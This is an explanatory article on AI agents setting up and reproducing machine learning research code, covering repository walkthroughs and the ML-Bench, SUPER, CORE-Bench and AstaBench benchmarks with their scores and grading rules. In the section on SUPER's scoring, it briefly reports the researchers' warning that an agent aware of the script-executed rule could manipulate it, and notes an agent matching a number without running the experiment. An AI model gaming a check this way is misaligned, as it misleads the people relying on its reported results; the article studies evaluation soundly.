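# AI agents setting up and reproducing results from machine learning research repositories

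## Why research code is hard to run, and what the agent is asked to do

Machine learning researchers often publish the code behind a paper in a repository, which is a folder of programs and documentation, sometimes with the data. Anyone who wants to check the paper's numbers or compare a new method with the old one must first get the code to run, which can take hours or days. Several research groups now test whether AI agents can do this work. In this literature, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model issues a command, reads the output and decides on the next command, until it submits an answer. The program around the model, which supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits, is called the *scaffold*.

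The aim is *computational reproducibility*, which *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines as getting a study's results again from the code and data that its authors provide. A program runs only in a suitable *environment*, meaning the operating system, language version, packages, drivers and settings that it relies on. Each package the code needs is a *dependency*, and most dependencies have dependencies of their own. Authors can preserve an environment by writing a Dockerfile, a recipe from which a computer automatically builds an isolated environment called a *container*. But they often provide only a list of packages and a page of instructions with the code.

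### One repository, from download to number

INFOTABS is a collection of statements about tables from Wikipedia, and a model has to decide whether the table supports each statement, contradicts it or does neither. The code is public, in utahnlp's *infotabs-code*. In *NLP Reproducibility For All*, Storks, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked some of their students to train the smaller ("base") version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the tables in one particular text format. The target was the published accuracy of 68.06% on the development set, and the students also had to report accuracy on three test sets.

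The user first clones the repository (downloads a copy) and reads the README, the file of instructions. The README lists the language version as "python 3.6+", which covers every release since 2016. One command installs the listed packages. The user has to download the data separately and unpack them into a folder with the right name. Two scripts then turn the tables into text and the text into numbers that the model can read. Both scripts cover several text formats, and the user disables the ones that aren't needed. The README explains only one format, in which each table becomes a paragraph. The exercise needs a different, structured format that comes from an earlier dataset called TabFact, so the user has to look for it in the scripts.

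The user also has to set the arguments of the training command. The example in the README trains `roberta-large`, the bigger model, on the paragraph format, and evaluates it on the development set and only one of the three test sets. Someone who copies it gets a run without errors and a plausible accuracy, but for the wrong experiment. A saved model in the same example has a development accuracy of about 76.8% in its file name, which a user who hasn't checked the target could mistake for success. The explanations of two arguments, `save_dir` and `save_folder`, appear to be swapped relative to the example. The program saves a model and its scores after every pass over the data, so the user still has to decide which pass gives the number to report.

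Paths also cause errors, because the README's commands locate files relative to the current folder and work only from the folder the authors intended. A later part of the README repeats the preprocessing after moving into `scripts` instead of `scripts/preprocess`, and from there the path `./../../temp` points outside the repository. Another command reads `test_dev.txt`, though the preceding step produces `dev.txt`. The authors also note in a to-do list that they cleaned many of the table files by hand and have not yet released the extraction code, so a user can start from the cleaned files but can't regenerate them.

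Even with these problems, INFOTABS is not a bad repository. Storks and colleagues got it working with two hours of setup and two hours of running, and it had the shortest median setup time among students of the three papers in their study.

### A version conflict, step by step

Version trouble is easier to see in the repository for *LinkBERT* (Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang, 2022), a paper about a language model trained on linked documents. Its fairly careful setup instructions create an environment with Python 3.8, then install version 1.10.1 of the neural network library PyTorch, in a build for CUDA 11.3. CUDA is Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics processors (GPUs). The instructions also fix, or "pin", the versions of three other libraries, including `transformers` at 4.9.1, and leave three more unpinned. The packages around the repository have kept changing, but the repository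 itself last changed on 5 April 2022, six days after its creation, according to Ecosyste.ms' *LinkBERT* entry, last synchronised in March 2025.

Suppose an agent works on a machine with Python 3.12 and an Nvidia H100 GPU, both newer than the pinned PyTorch. It skips the line that creates the Python 3.8 environment and installs the packages. The installer, pip, looks for a build of PyTorch 1.10.1 for Python 3.12. There isn't one, because that version came out in 2021 and Python 3.12 in 2023, so pip stops with an error. The agent then removes the version number and installs the current PyTorch.

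Now `transformers` 4.9.1 fails to install. It depends on an old release of `tokenizers`, which also has no prebuilt package for Python 3.12. Pip tries to compile it from source instead, which fails on any machine without a Rust compiler. So the agent unpins `transformers` too. Everything installs, but the training script, written for the 2021 version, may call functions that later releases renamed or removed. Each repair fixed the latest error but took the environment further from the one that produced the paper's results.

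Going back to create the Python 3.8 environment was the better choice. Even in that environment, the install command needs an edit because one of the unpinned packages is `sklearn`, a name that the scikit-learn maintainers have since retired. Installing it now raises an error, and pip then installs none of the other packages in the command. Replacing the name with `scikit-learn` fixes the problem.

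The remaining problem is the GPU, an H100. A PyTorch build for CUDA 11.3 contains no compiled code for it, so the packages import normally but the first computation on the GPU fails. This is a version conflict in the strict sense, since no set of versions satisfies both the README and the machine. The agent can look for an older GPU, run slowly on the CPU, or upgrade PyTorch to a release that supports both Python 3.8 and the H100 without changing `transformers`. If it upgrades PyTorch, it should compare its scores with the paper's table, where the margins can be small. On GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, LinkBERT-base averages 79.6 and the older BERT-base averages 79.2. If a library change shifted the result by half a point, the shift would exceed the reported improvement without raising an error.

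The code for *Text-to-Table*, another 2022 paper, needs exactly version 0.10.2 of the fairseq library and a Python version below 3.9. In *SUPER*, Bogin and colleagues (2024) hired experts to solve 45 tasks in mostly little-known research repositories, including LinkBERT's. The paper's example of a typical dependency repair is downgrading `transformers` so that older code will run.

Their experts met many obstacles unrelated to versions. Code with hard-coded GPU calls crashes on a machine without a GPU until someone removes them. Data problems took the most code to fix, an average of 22.7 lines compared with 4.1 for dependency problems, partly because many of the tasks deliberately called for a dataset that the repository's documentation didn't cover. Bogin and colleagues also checked 100 tasks that a language model had written from READMEs and found that 19 were not feasible. A leading cause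 was missing resources, such as datasets behind dead or restricted links.

### Running the code, rewriting it, repeating the study

"Reproducing a paper" can mean at least three tasks: running the original code on the original data, rewriting the method from the paper's description without the code, or repeating the study with new data. The term alone doesn't show which task is meant. For example, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) call *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* a replication study, although they used the original materials wherever they could get them.

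The difference matters because the tasks fail for different reasons. Old code can stop running because a package changed, which is no evidence against the finding. A rewrite can fail because the paper omits a detail of the method, and a repetition with new data can fail because the result doesn't hold beyond the original data. The tasks also differ in what success shows. Code with a bug, for example, will reproduce the same faulty number when it is rerun. Siegel and colleagues state that their benchmark measures whether an agent can run the code and does not check the results printed in the paper.

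The main agent benchmarks all start with an existing repository. ML-Bench and SUPER have agents run experiments in machine learning repositories, CORE-Bench checks agents' answers about the output of a paper's code, and EnvBench (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) checks only the environment. In SUPER, the agent receives the repository, a description of the experiment, the metrics to report and any settings needed for correct solutions to give the same numbers. Some SUPER tasks stretch the definition of reproduction a little because they swap in a different dataset or model, so no paper reports the right answer.

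### How people fare

The most detailed study of people doing this work is by Storks and colleagues. They had 93 students in a natural language processing (NLP) course each reproduce a result from one of three papers. The team had already reproduced all three, with about two hours of setup for each. Students reported setup times from under an hour to nearly 30 hours. Their results were within 3% of the published figures on average, so the difficulty affected how long the work took rather than how accurate it was.

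Skill explained little of the variation in setup time. The best predictor was how well a student had understood an earlier assignment on building language models, which accounted for at most 18.5% of the variance. Understanding of the paper itself had no significant relation to setup time. Asked what obstacles they had faced, students most often named poorly specified dependencies (38 responses), followed by data and models that were hard to get (27), unclear instructions (17) and bugs in the code (16).

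Students in this study rated setting up the code, preprocessing the data and training the model as the three hardest steps. The setup times they reported included preprocessing, so the 30 hours were not all spent installing packages. Bogin et al. and Eliseeva et al. both cite the study as showing that setup is the hardest part of reproducing a result, which is slightly stronger than what it found.

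To find their three papers, Storks and colleagues tried 24, all with public code and data. They reproduced four and dropped one of those because it was too quick. The other 20 aren't necessarily irreproducible, because the team allowed itself only two hours of setup and four hours of running time on a single GPU. Common reasons for failure included long training times, code that didn't suit their computing cluster, incomplete documentation and results that didn't match.

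A more favourable count comes from the 2022 edition of a yearly challenge in which volunteers, mostly students, try to reproduce papers from leading conferences. Siegel and colleagues found that 18 of the 28 papers with code and data were completely reproducible. For six of the 28, participants could not fully reproduce the results even after corresponding with the original authors. "Completely" probably covers different things for different papers. Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023) explain in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* that participants could test all of a paper's central claims or only some, and could choose whether to reuse the authors' code. Participants also picked their own papers, and the organisers accepted only 45 of the 74 reports they received, so this is not a random sample of the field.

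Gundersen and colleagues started from 30 highly cited AI studies and set aside eight whose data or hardware they could not practically obtain. Of the remaining 22, they reproduced six fully and five in part. Stricter criteria give much lower figures. According to Storks and colleagues, a 2021 review of NLP research by Belz and colleagues found accurate reproduction in at most 14% of experiments. Because human success rates range from 14% to 64%, an agent's score can be meaningfully compared with a human rate only if both were measured on the same tasks, under the same time limit and with the same rule for what counts as a match.

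Like research code, other software is often badly documented. In a 2020 survey of software developers by Aghajani and colleagues, cited by Eliseeva and colleagues, 68% considered incomplete documentation of installation, deployment and release a significant issue, and 63% were concerned about inappropriate installation instructions. The survey measured opinions about software in general rather than how often installations fail. Eliseeva and colleagues tested installation on 391 actively maintained Python repositories, using a fixed script that picks a Python version and installs whatever a project's configuration files list. For 62 of the repositories, an automatic check then found no missing packages.

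Bogin and colleagues paid their experts $30 to $40 an hour, told them to skip any task that needed more than an hour of installation, and capped the total time at four hours, with occasional extensions. Fifty solutions cost $6,580, or about $130 each, and the team kept 45. They had cut the experiments down to run in under ten minutes without a GPU, so very little of that money can have paid for time spent waiting for models to train.

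## Tests on machine learning repositories: ML-Bench and SUPER

In 2024, researchers tested agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o on two benchmarks of machine learning repositories, ML-Bench and SUPER. The highest success rates were 76% on ML-Bench and 16% on the full tasks in SUPER. Both scores are now out of date, and newer models do much better on SUPER. The gap between the 2024 scores shows how much a success rate depends on where the tasks come from and what counts as success.

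### ML-Bench: popular repositories

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *ML-BENCH* from 18 popular repositories, including Google's BERT language model and PyTorch-GAN, a collection of image generators. Eight computer science graduate students read the repositories' README files and picked about nine practical tasks from each. For each task, they listed the arguments a user would be likely to change, such as the learning rate or batch size, and combined different values. ChatGPT then phrased each combination as a request, and a template supplied the matching reference code. The GPT-4o results come from a 2024 revision of the paper.

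ML-Bench reports 9,641 examples from 18 repositories, but very few of them test an agent. The team used the 9,313 training examples to fine-tune small open models. The test set has 260 examples from 14 of the repositories, and to save money the team ran agents on only 68 of them, about a quarter. The published total seems to count those 68 twice, since the training and test sets add up to 9,573.

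The benchmark has two versions. In ML-LLM-Bench, everything the code needs is already installed. A model reads the request and writes a shell command or Python code, but cannot run it. When given the repository's files, GPT-4o was right on its first attempt 33.0% of the time and at least once in five attempts 46.2% of the time. Its first-attempt score rose only to 36.4% when it was given the exact README passage it needed, and was 26.2% when it was given passages from an automatic keyword search.

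Even when given the right README passage, GPT-4o succeeded on 31% of the shell scripts, compared with 57% of the Python code. A shell command can fail because of one wrong argument name, such as `--lr` where the script expects `--learning-rate`.

In ML-Agent-Bench, the agent starts in a container that lacks the essential packages. It has to install them, download any missing data, find the right command and save it in a script such as `run.sh`. GPT-4o succeeded on 76.47% of these tasks with the OpenDevin scaffold (later renamed OpenHands), at an average cost of $0.25 per solved task.

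That is more than twice its first-attempt score in the prepared environment, even though the agent has more work to do, probably because an agent can run its code, read the error and try again. In one run that Tang and colleagues describe, the agent was asked to train a model called Cluster GAN with a learning rate of 0.0001, 100 epochs (passes over the data), a batch size of 16 and an image size of 128. It first wrote a script that called `main.py`, which didn't exist. After reading the error, it switched to the correct file, `clustergan.py`, but the run failed again because it passed argument names that this file doesn't accept.

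If the agent had also looked up the argument names and the training had run, it would have passed, whatever the generated images looked like. ML-Bench counts a run as successful if the code executes and follows the arguments in the request. *SUPER* notes in its comparison of benchmarks that ML-Bench doesn't check whether the resulting metrics are correct. A run with the right arguments but badly prepared data could therefore pass.

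The check also depends on a correct list of required arguments. In one BERT example in the paper, the request is for 10,000 warm-up steps, but the argument list has 1,000 and a smaller model than the one requested. This may only be a slip in the appendix, but if the test set has similar errors, they could explain some of the tasks that people failed.

The human annotators solved 59 of 68 examples (86.8%). GPT-4o scored 76.47%, which is 52 of 68, although the paper's results table lists 51. With so few examples, a gap of seven or eight could easily be due to chance. A bigger problem is that the annotators may not have had to install anything, since Tang and colleagues list the human score with the results for the prepared environment. These scores are therefore not enough to tell whether GPT-4o was close to human performance on the whole task, including installation.

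The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-4, an earlier model, succeeded on 58.8% of the tasks when run in OpenDevin, 42.6% in SWE-Agent and 8.8% in AutoGen.

### SUPER: repositories that few people use

SUPER covers code that has few users and often little documentation. Bogin and colleagues started from Papers With Code, a database that links papers to their repositories, and kept text-related papers with repositories from 2021 or later. They used GitHub stars, which are user bookmarks, as a rough measure of popularity. The median was 14 stars for the repositories behind the expert tasks and 23 for those behind the automatically generated tasks, compared with 9,632 for ML-Bench. The expert set includes some well-known projects, such as Stanford's ColBERT, which had 2,826 stars.

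The benchmark has three sets of tasks:

- The *expert* set is the 45 complete tasks that the hired experts solved, each from a different repository.
- The *masked* set has 152 smaller problems cut out of those 45 solutions.
- The *auto* set has 604 tasks that GPT-4o wrote from README files. It has no solutions, and its purpose is to help people develop and train agents.

To produce the auto set, the team filtered 5,915 repositories, first with software and then with GPT-4o. GPT-4o kept a repository if it worked with a standard dataset and a familiar family of models, could run without a GPU, and gave an example command in its README. That left 1,006 repositories, and 604 of them yielded a usable task.

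#### From an expert's notebook to a reference answer

The researchers wrote each task in the expert set themselves. They started from an experiment that the README or a script in the repository already covered and changed the dataset or the model where they could. An expert then solved the task in a notebook, a document made of code blocks ("cells") that run one after another. The solutions averaged 14.4 cells and 44.3 lines of code.

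Experts submitted the notebook and the final numbers, and recorded the exact version of the repository, the version of every installed package, and any decision the task had left open. For example, if the task gave no batch size and the expert chose 8, the team added that choice to the instructions.

The researchers then ran each notebook in their own environment. They checked that repeated runs gave the same results to within 0.01, and they used the output as the reference answer. They dropped solutions they couldn't run there, including any that needed a different version of Python.

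Many of the reference answers are almost useless for evaluating the method in the paper, because the tasks keep the runs short. A task might require the agent to load only the first ten examples of a dataset or to train for a single epoch. But the resulting accuracy still depends on the data, the model and the settings, so an agent that reports the same number as the expert has probably run the same experiment.

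SUPER kept only tasks that an expert had solved, so it has no human success rate to compare with the 59 of 68 in ML-Bench.

#### How masking works

The paper's opening example is a request to train a model from a research repository with a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) and evaluate it on the user's own dataset. A solution goes through these steps:

1. Install the packages.
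2. Download the dataset.
3. Change the code so that it loads this dataset.
4. Start the training script, which stops because of an incompatible package that the repository doesn't list.
5. Install a compatible version and run the training again.
6. Report the metrics.

An agent that fails at step 5 gets the same final score as one that fails at step 1, so the researchers use masking to test one difficulty at a time. They remove the cells in the expert's notebook that deal with one difficulty, here the package repair in step 5. The agent's goal is then to reach a later cell with a clear sign of success, such as a training script that prints its metrics when it finishes.

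Before the agent starts, the system runs the cells that don't depend on the missing ones. In this example, the packages, the dataset and the new loading code are already in place. The agent sees those cells and their outputs as its own history, along with a short instruction to fix the error and complete the training. It can solve the problem in any way and doesn't have to recover the expert's code.

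The idea comes from cloze tests, in which a student fills in words missing from a text. It also resembles how many people use coding assistants, when they have done part of the work and want help with one error. Data problems make up 24% of the 152 sub-problems, dependencies 20% and configuration 13%. Another 25% involve reaching the goal itself, such as by running the evaluation script and reading the metrics from its output file.

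#### Three ways to score the same run

*Accuracy* is the share of requested values that match the reference answer to within 0.01. An agent that gets one of two requested numbers right scores 50% on that task. An average accuracy of 16% is therefore not quite the same as solving 16% of the tasks, although Bogin and colleagues describe it that way.

A *landmark* is a piece of output showing that the agent reached a certain step, such as a message that training has completed. The researchers chose two to six landmarks for each expert solution, three on average. The landmark score is the share of these landmarks that appear anywhere in the agent's outputs.

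The auto set has no expert solutions, so it uses a cruder measure called *script-executed*. The agent passes if the script named in the task runs for at least ten seconds without raising an exception (Python's term for an error that interrupts a program). The ten-second minimum rules out scripts that stop immediately with a message about a missing argument, which doesn't always count as an exception.

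Suppose the optimizer task requires two numbers and has three landmarks: the data has loaded, training has completed, and the evaluation has printed its results. The three scores could then be as follows.

| What happens | Accuracy | Landmarks | Script-executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data loads, but the agent never fixes the package conflict | 0% | 1 of 3 | Fail |
| Everything runs, but with the old optimizer | Probably 0% | 3 of 3 | Pass |
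| Everything runs correctly, but the agent copies one number wrongly | 50% | 3 of 3 | Pass |
| The agent reports both numbers correctly, but the script crashes at the end while drawing a figure | 100% | 3 of 3 | Fail |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone relying on the result, because the agent has run the wrong experiment and only the accuracy score shows the error.

Bogin and colleagues checked the script-executed measure against the other two on the masked set, using runs by their own agent, ReAct-SUPER. It agreed with the landmark score in 90% of cases, when reaching more than half of the landmarks counted as success, but with accuracy in only 69%. Some disagreements were cases like the one in the last row of the table. In others, the script ran long enough to pass but failed much later.

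The 69% agreement with accuracy is weaker than it sounds. ReAct-SUPER with GPT-4o had an accuracy of 41.6% on the masked set, so if the check used those runs, a rule that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with accuracy about 58% of the time. Script-executed is a reasonable sign that an agent got an experiment running, but it doesn't reliably show that the answer is right. The researchers also warn that an agent that knew about the rule could manipulate it.

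### What agents scored on SUPER in 2024

The team tested three scaffolds. ReAct is a loop in which the model writes a thought and a command, then reads the output. ReAct-SUPER adds a command for editing files. SWE-Agent, which other researchers had built to fix reported software bugs, also has tools for opening files and scrolling through them.

| Scaffold and model | Expert accuracy | Expert landmarks | Masked accuracy | Masked landmarks |
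|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4o | 16.3% | 36.8% | 46.1% | 74.9% |
| ReAct-SUPER, GPT-4o | 14.4% | 42.6% | 41.6% | 72.5% |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 12.2% | 33.6% | 37.0% | 65.7% |
| ReAct-SUPER, Llama 3.1 70B | 6.1% | 9.6% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| SWE-Agent, Mixtral 8x22B | 1.1% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 26.6% |

The GPT-4o scores on the expert set are averages of three runs, with a spread of one to two points in accuracy. SWE-Agent's lead over ReAct-SUPER on this set is too small to be meaningful, and ReAct-SUPER reached more landmarks.

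Each task allowed 30 minutes for running commands, not counting the time the model took to reply. The model could read at most 600,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in an expert or auto task and 400,000 in a masked one. The agent reread its history at every step, and each rereading counted toward this limit, so long outputs used it up quickly. The log of an installation or a training run can reach 10,000 to 40,000 tokens. To save space, the scaffolds cut older outputs to their last 500 characters. An agent that hit a limit before submitting an answer got zero for accuracy but kept its credit for landmarks, which is one reason the landmark scores are so much higher.

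The gap between 46% on the sub-problems and 16% on the full tasks is roughly what accumulating errors would produce. Each expert task has about 3.4 sub-problems, so an agent with an independent 46% chance of solving each one would finish about 7% of the full tasks. The real figure is higher, probably because the difficulties cluster in some repositories, where almost nothing goes well, while most things go well in others. Agents did best on sub-problems that gave them an error message to work from.

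On the expert set, Mixtral with SWE-Agent reached no landmarks in any of the 45 tasks, yet its accuracy was 1.1%, the equivalent of half a task. It must have guessed a value or found it by a route that the landmarks didn't cover. Half a task hardly matters, but it shows that a matching number doesn't prove the agent ran the experiment.

Bogin and colleagues ran agents on 250 of the 604 tasks in the auto set. GPT-4o passed 18.8% with ReAct-SUPER, 18.0% with SWE-Agent and 14.0% with ReAct. The ranking was mostly the same as on the masked set, so they suggest using the auto tasks for development. The auto set is an imprecise measure, though. With plain ReAct, the smaller and cheaper GPT-4o mini passed 16.0%, slightly more than GPT-4o.

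### Why 76% and 16% can both be right

The two results come from nearly the same model, since ML-Bench used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and SUPER used the August 2024 version. The scaffolds were different, OpenDevin for ML-Bench and SWE-Agent for SUPER, but the tasks differ much more.

Agents probably do better on popular repositories for two reasons. When thousands of people use a repository, some of them report broken instructions, which gives the maintainers a reason to fix them. The model is also more likely to have seen the code during training. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tried to reduce it by rewriting the inputs and outputs by hand, but a model can still use what it already knows about the repository. For example, one that has seen many BERT commands may not need the README to get the argument names right.

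The benchmarks also differ in how much the documentation helps. ML-Bench takes its requests from README examples and changes some of the values, so an agent that finds the right example has most of its answer. In SUPER's expert tasks, the agent often has to read the code to work out where to add a new dataset.

The third difference is the rule for success, since ML-Bench accepts a run with the right arguments and SUPER's accuracy score requires the right numbers. SUPER's results on its auto tasks suggest that the stricter rule doesn't explain most of the gap. These tasks come from READMEs, as ML-Bench's do, and an agent passes if the script runs. GPT-4o passed fewer than one in five of them, although this rule is looser than ML-Bench's because it doesn't check the arguments.

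GPT-4o did far worse in SUPER's repositories than in ML-Bench's, even with generous scoring. If about a fifth of the auto tasks were impossible, as in the team's sample, and GPT-4o passed none of those, it passed only about 23% of the rest. On the expert set, GPT-4o with SWE-Agent got 37% on the landmark score, which gives credit for every step reached.

The repositories and their documentation probably account for more of the gap than the scoring does, but this is an inference, because neither paper changed one factor at a time. The auto tasks also had to run without a GPU and under SUPER's time and token limits, and some may have needed a different Python version, which would have made them harder.

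SUPER was the better guide to how well agents could run the code of an ordinary research paper in 2024, because most papers don't have a repository with 10,000 stars. ML-Bench was more informative about how well agents could get a well-known library to do what its documentation describes.

### Scores since 2024

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where most of the SUPER team worked, later included the 45 expert tasks in AstaBench, a larger collection of benchmarks for scientific research (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025). *AstaBench* reports that a ReAct agent scored 41% on these tasks with GPT-5 and 37% with the smaller GPT-5 mini. All the other agents tested scored below 25%. With only 45 tasks, the four-point difference between the two models is weak evidence that GPT-5 is better at them.

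The scores of 16% in 2024 and 41% in 2025 don't cleanly measure progress in the models, because the agents worked with different tools and Bragg and colleagues slightly modified some of the benchmarks in the collection. A better comparison comes from within AstaBench, where switching the ReAct agent from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5 raised its score on the SUPER tasks by 24.8 points. That puts o3 at about 16%, close to GPT-4o's score with SWE-Agent a year earlier. The same switch added five points or less on most of the other benchmarks in the collection.

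The jump therefore came from the model, at least with this scaffold. But with another scaffold, Smolagents Coder, GPT-5 did worse on coding tasks than earlier models. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for agents that work like ReAct.

Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), from 30 April, gives newer results for the collection as a whole, covering six more recent models, all running in ReAct. The best scores in the "Code & Execution" category rose substantially, and GPT-5.5 came first. That category combines the SUPER tasks with CORE-Bench and DS-1000, a set of data science exercises. The post doesn't give separate scores for the three, so some of the rise could come from the other two benchmarks. The 41% from 2025 very likely understates what the newest models can do on SUPER, but the post doesn't show by how much.

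Future scores on these tasks may also be harder to interpret. Ai2 says the company General Reasoning has turned the expert tasks into an environment on its platform for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. A model trained on the 45 tasks could score well on them without being any better at setting up new repositories.

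## CORE-Bench: reproducing a published result with more or less help

CORE-Bench keeps the task whole and varies how much help the agent gets, whereas SUPER's masked tasks isolate one difficulty by removing a piece of an expert's solution. Siegel and colleagues wrote questions about the output of code from 90 papers and asked the same questions at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level the agent receives the finished output, and at the hardest it receives only the code, the data and a README. Comparing the agent's scores across levels gives an estimate of how much of the difficulty lies in setup.

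The scores below date from 2024. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's authors, declared in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the hardest level was solved.

### From 5,090 capsules to 90 papers

The papers come from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish *capsules*, which package code with the data and environment it needs. Siegel and colleagues chose the site because they needed about a hundred papers from several fields, and checking whether an ordinary repository's results can be reproduced can take a few hours. Each capsule gave them a working environment, which they could withhold from the agent.

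The CORE-Bench team collected the details of all 5,090 capsules on CodeOcean. Of these, 1,657 used Python or R and belonged to computer science, social science or medicine. To qualify, a capsule also needed a publicly accessible paper and a README, had to be smaller than 10 GB, and had to finish in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware and run again on a local machine. A fairly simple command had to start the analysis, and the output files had to be labeled clearly enough for the team to write questions about them. The results also had to vary little from run to run. The team rejected one capsule whose "spike probability" was 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second.

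The final set has 37 papers from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. The team used 45 of the 90 papers to develop its agent and kept the other 45 for testing. Only 18 of the test papers are from computer science, so CORE-Bench is a less direct test of machine learning code than SUPER is.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for taking its papers from CodeOcean, which it calls a clear selection bias towards projects that already reproduce. Siegel and colleagues saw no need for irreproducible papers, because they wanted to measure whether an agent can run code. That is a fair answer if the aim is to compare agents, but it is less satisfactory for a journal that wants to use an agent to check submissions, because the journal also needs to know whether the agent would notice a paper that fails. Every CORE-Bench task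 has an answer, so the benchmark never penalises an agent for reporting a number when a result can't be reproduced.

### What the agent receives at each level

Suppose an agent must report a neural network's accuracy on its test data after the tenth epoch. The answer is the same at all three levels, but the agent needs more steps to find it at each successive level.

| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
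|---|---|---|
| Easy | The complete output of a successful run | Find the accuracy in the output |
| Medium | The code and data, a Dockerfile and instructions for using it | Run the Docker command, then find the accuracy |
| Hard | The code, the data and the README | Install the packages, work out the command, run it, then find the accuracy |

The 90 papers have 181 questions in total, and each paper is used at three difficulty levels, which makes 270 tasks. The papers and questions are the same at every level, so a lower score at Hard can't be due to harder papers.

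At the Hard level, the agent gets neither the authors' run script nor the Dockerfile. The prompt describes in words which code to run, but the agent has to find the exact command and build an environment in which it works. The team wanted capsules that start with a simple command because a long series of steps would have been difficult to describe in the prompt.

Each attempt ran on its own virtual machine, with a limit of two hours and $4 in model fees. Running the whole benchmark one task at a time could have taken more than 20 days. With hundreds of machines in parallel, it took a little over two hours.

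### How the grading works

The agent writes its answers to a file called `report.json`, and a program compares them with the results of three runs the team did by hand.

Some code gives a slightly different result each time, for example because training starts from random weights. For these questions, the grader accepts any answer inside a 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which the next run should fall 95% of the time. Siegel and colleagues took the idea from Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, who used such intervals to judge whether a repeated study differs from the original by more than chance. If the results follow a normal distribution, the interval has a standard formula, which University of Maryland's *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005) derives:

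$$\bar{x} \pm t_{\alpha/2,\,n-1}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $n$ runs, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The factor $t$, from Student's t distribution, widens the interval because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The square root accounts for both the randomness of the next run and the uncertainty in the mean.

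As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the three manual runs gave accuracies of 90%, 91% and 92%. The mean is 91 and the standard deviation is 1. With three runs, $t$ is 4.303 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval extends 4.97 points on either side of the mean:

$$91 \pm 4.303 \times 1 \times 1.155 \approx 91 \pm 4.97$$

The grader would accept anything from about 86.0% to 96.0%. This interval is much wider than the two-point range of the runs, mainly because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Thirty runs with the same mean and standard deviation would give an interval of about 88.9% to 93.1%. An agent that got 87% because of a small mistake in the settings would pass with three manual runs and fail with thirty.

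This leniency affects few answers, because only 17 of the 181 questions have results that vary. When a number came out the same in all three runs, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which leaves the grader no tolerance. Kapoor reports that Nicholas Carlini, who had run the benchmark with a different scaffold, later found that it had marked correct answers wrong over tiny differences in the last decimal places. Some tasks also had faulty questions or reference answers, which *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected.

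An agent gets credit for a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly. This rule is stricter than SUPER's, which gives half credit for one right number out of two. Each paper has one to eight questions, two on average, and at least one question in each task has an answer that is hard to guess, such as an open-ended number. An agent that answered each question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 64% of tasks with two questions and 17% of tasks with eight.

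### Scores in 2024

Siegel and colleagues tested two scaffolds, AutoGPT and CORE-Agent. They gave AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, a tool for asking a model about images. CORE-Agent is their adaptation of AutoGPT, with hints for each level and a check that the answer file has the right format. They ran each scaffold with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

| Scaffold and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
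|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The CORE-Agent scores are averages of three runs, while AutoGPT ran only once to save money. The launch post, AI as Normal Technology's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, reports a best score of 22% for CORE-Agent at Hard, apparently from a single run that solved 10 of the 45 tasks.

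The 95% confidence intervals for CORE-Agent with GPT-4o extend less than five points either way, but they cover only the variation between runs on the same 45 papers. A different sample of 45 papers from the same source could easily change the scores by 12 to 14 points.

The agent was also inconsistent. Over three attempts at Hard, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o solved 31.1% of the tasks (14 papers) at least once, but only 8.9% (4 papers) every time. Someone using this agent in 2024 could have gained a good deal by running it several times, if they could recognise the right answer.

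CORE-Bench tested the same version of GPT-4o as ML-Bench, but the model's score at the Hard level is much closer to the 16% on SUPER's expert tasks than to the 76% on ML-Bench.

### What the drop from Medium to Hard says about setup

With GPT-4o, agents scored almost the same on Medium, where they had to run the code in a ready-made environment, as on Easy, where they didn't have to run it. CORE-Agent's score fell by about two points and AutoGPT's rose by two, which is a single task. With GPT-4o mini, CORE-Agent's score fell by 12 points, but its scores varied so much between runs that the size of this drop is uncertain. In one run, GPT-4o mini ignored the Docker instructions and tried to install everything by hand until it ran out of context.

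CORE-Agent with GPT-4o scored 36 points lower on Hard than on Medium. The papers, questions and model were the same, so this is good evidence that the environment and the run command matter a lot.

However, the Hard score understates how often the agent got the code running, because an agent can set everything up correctly and then misread a figure, as it would have at Easy. Dividing the Hard score by the Medium score roughly corrects for this and gives 37%. If the agent solved no paper at Hard that it would have failed at Medium, this is how often it got through setup on papers whose questions it could answer. The rate for all 45 papers was probably lower, since the papers with the most readable output also tend to be in Python, where installation is usually quicker. The same calculation for AutoGPT gives 18%, but from only three solved tasks.

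The drop doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from installation, because the Dockerfile and the run script are removed together. Installation was probably the larger problem, since the commands were simple by design and described in the prompt, and the team's logs often showed agents stuck on dependency versions. A fourth level that removed only the Dockerfile and kept the run script would have isolated the effect of installation.

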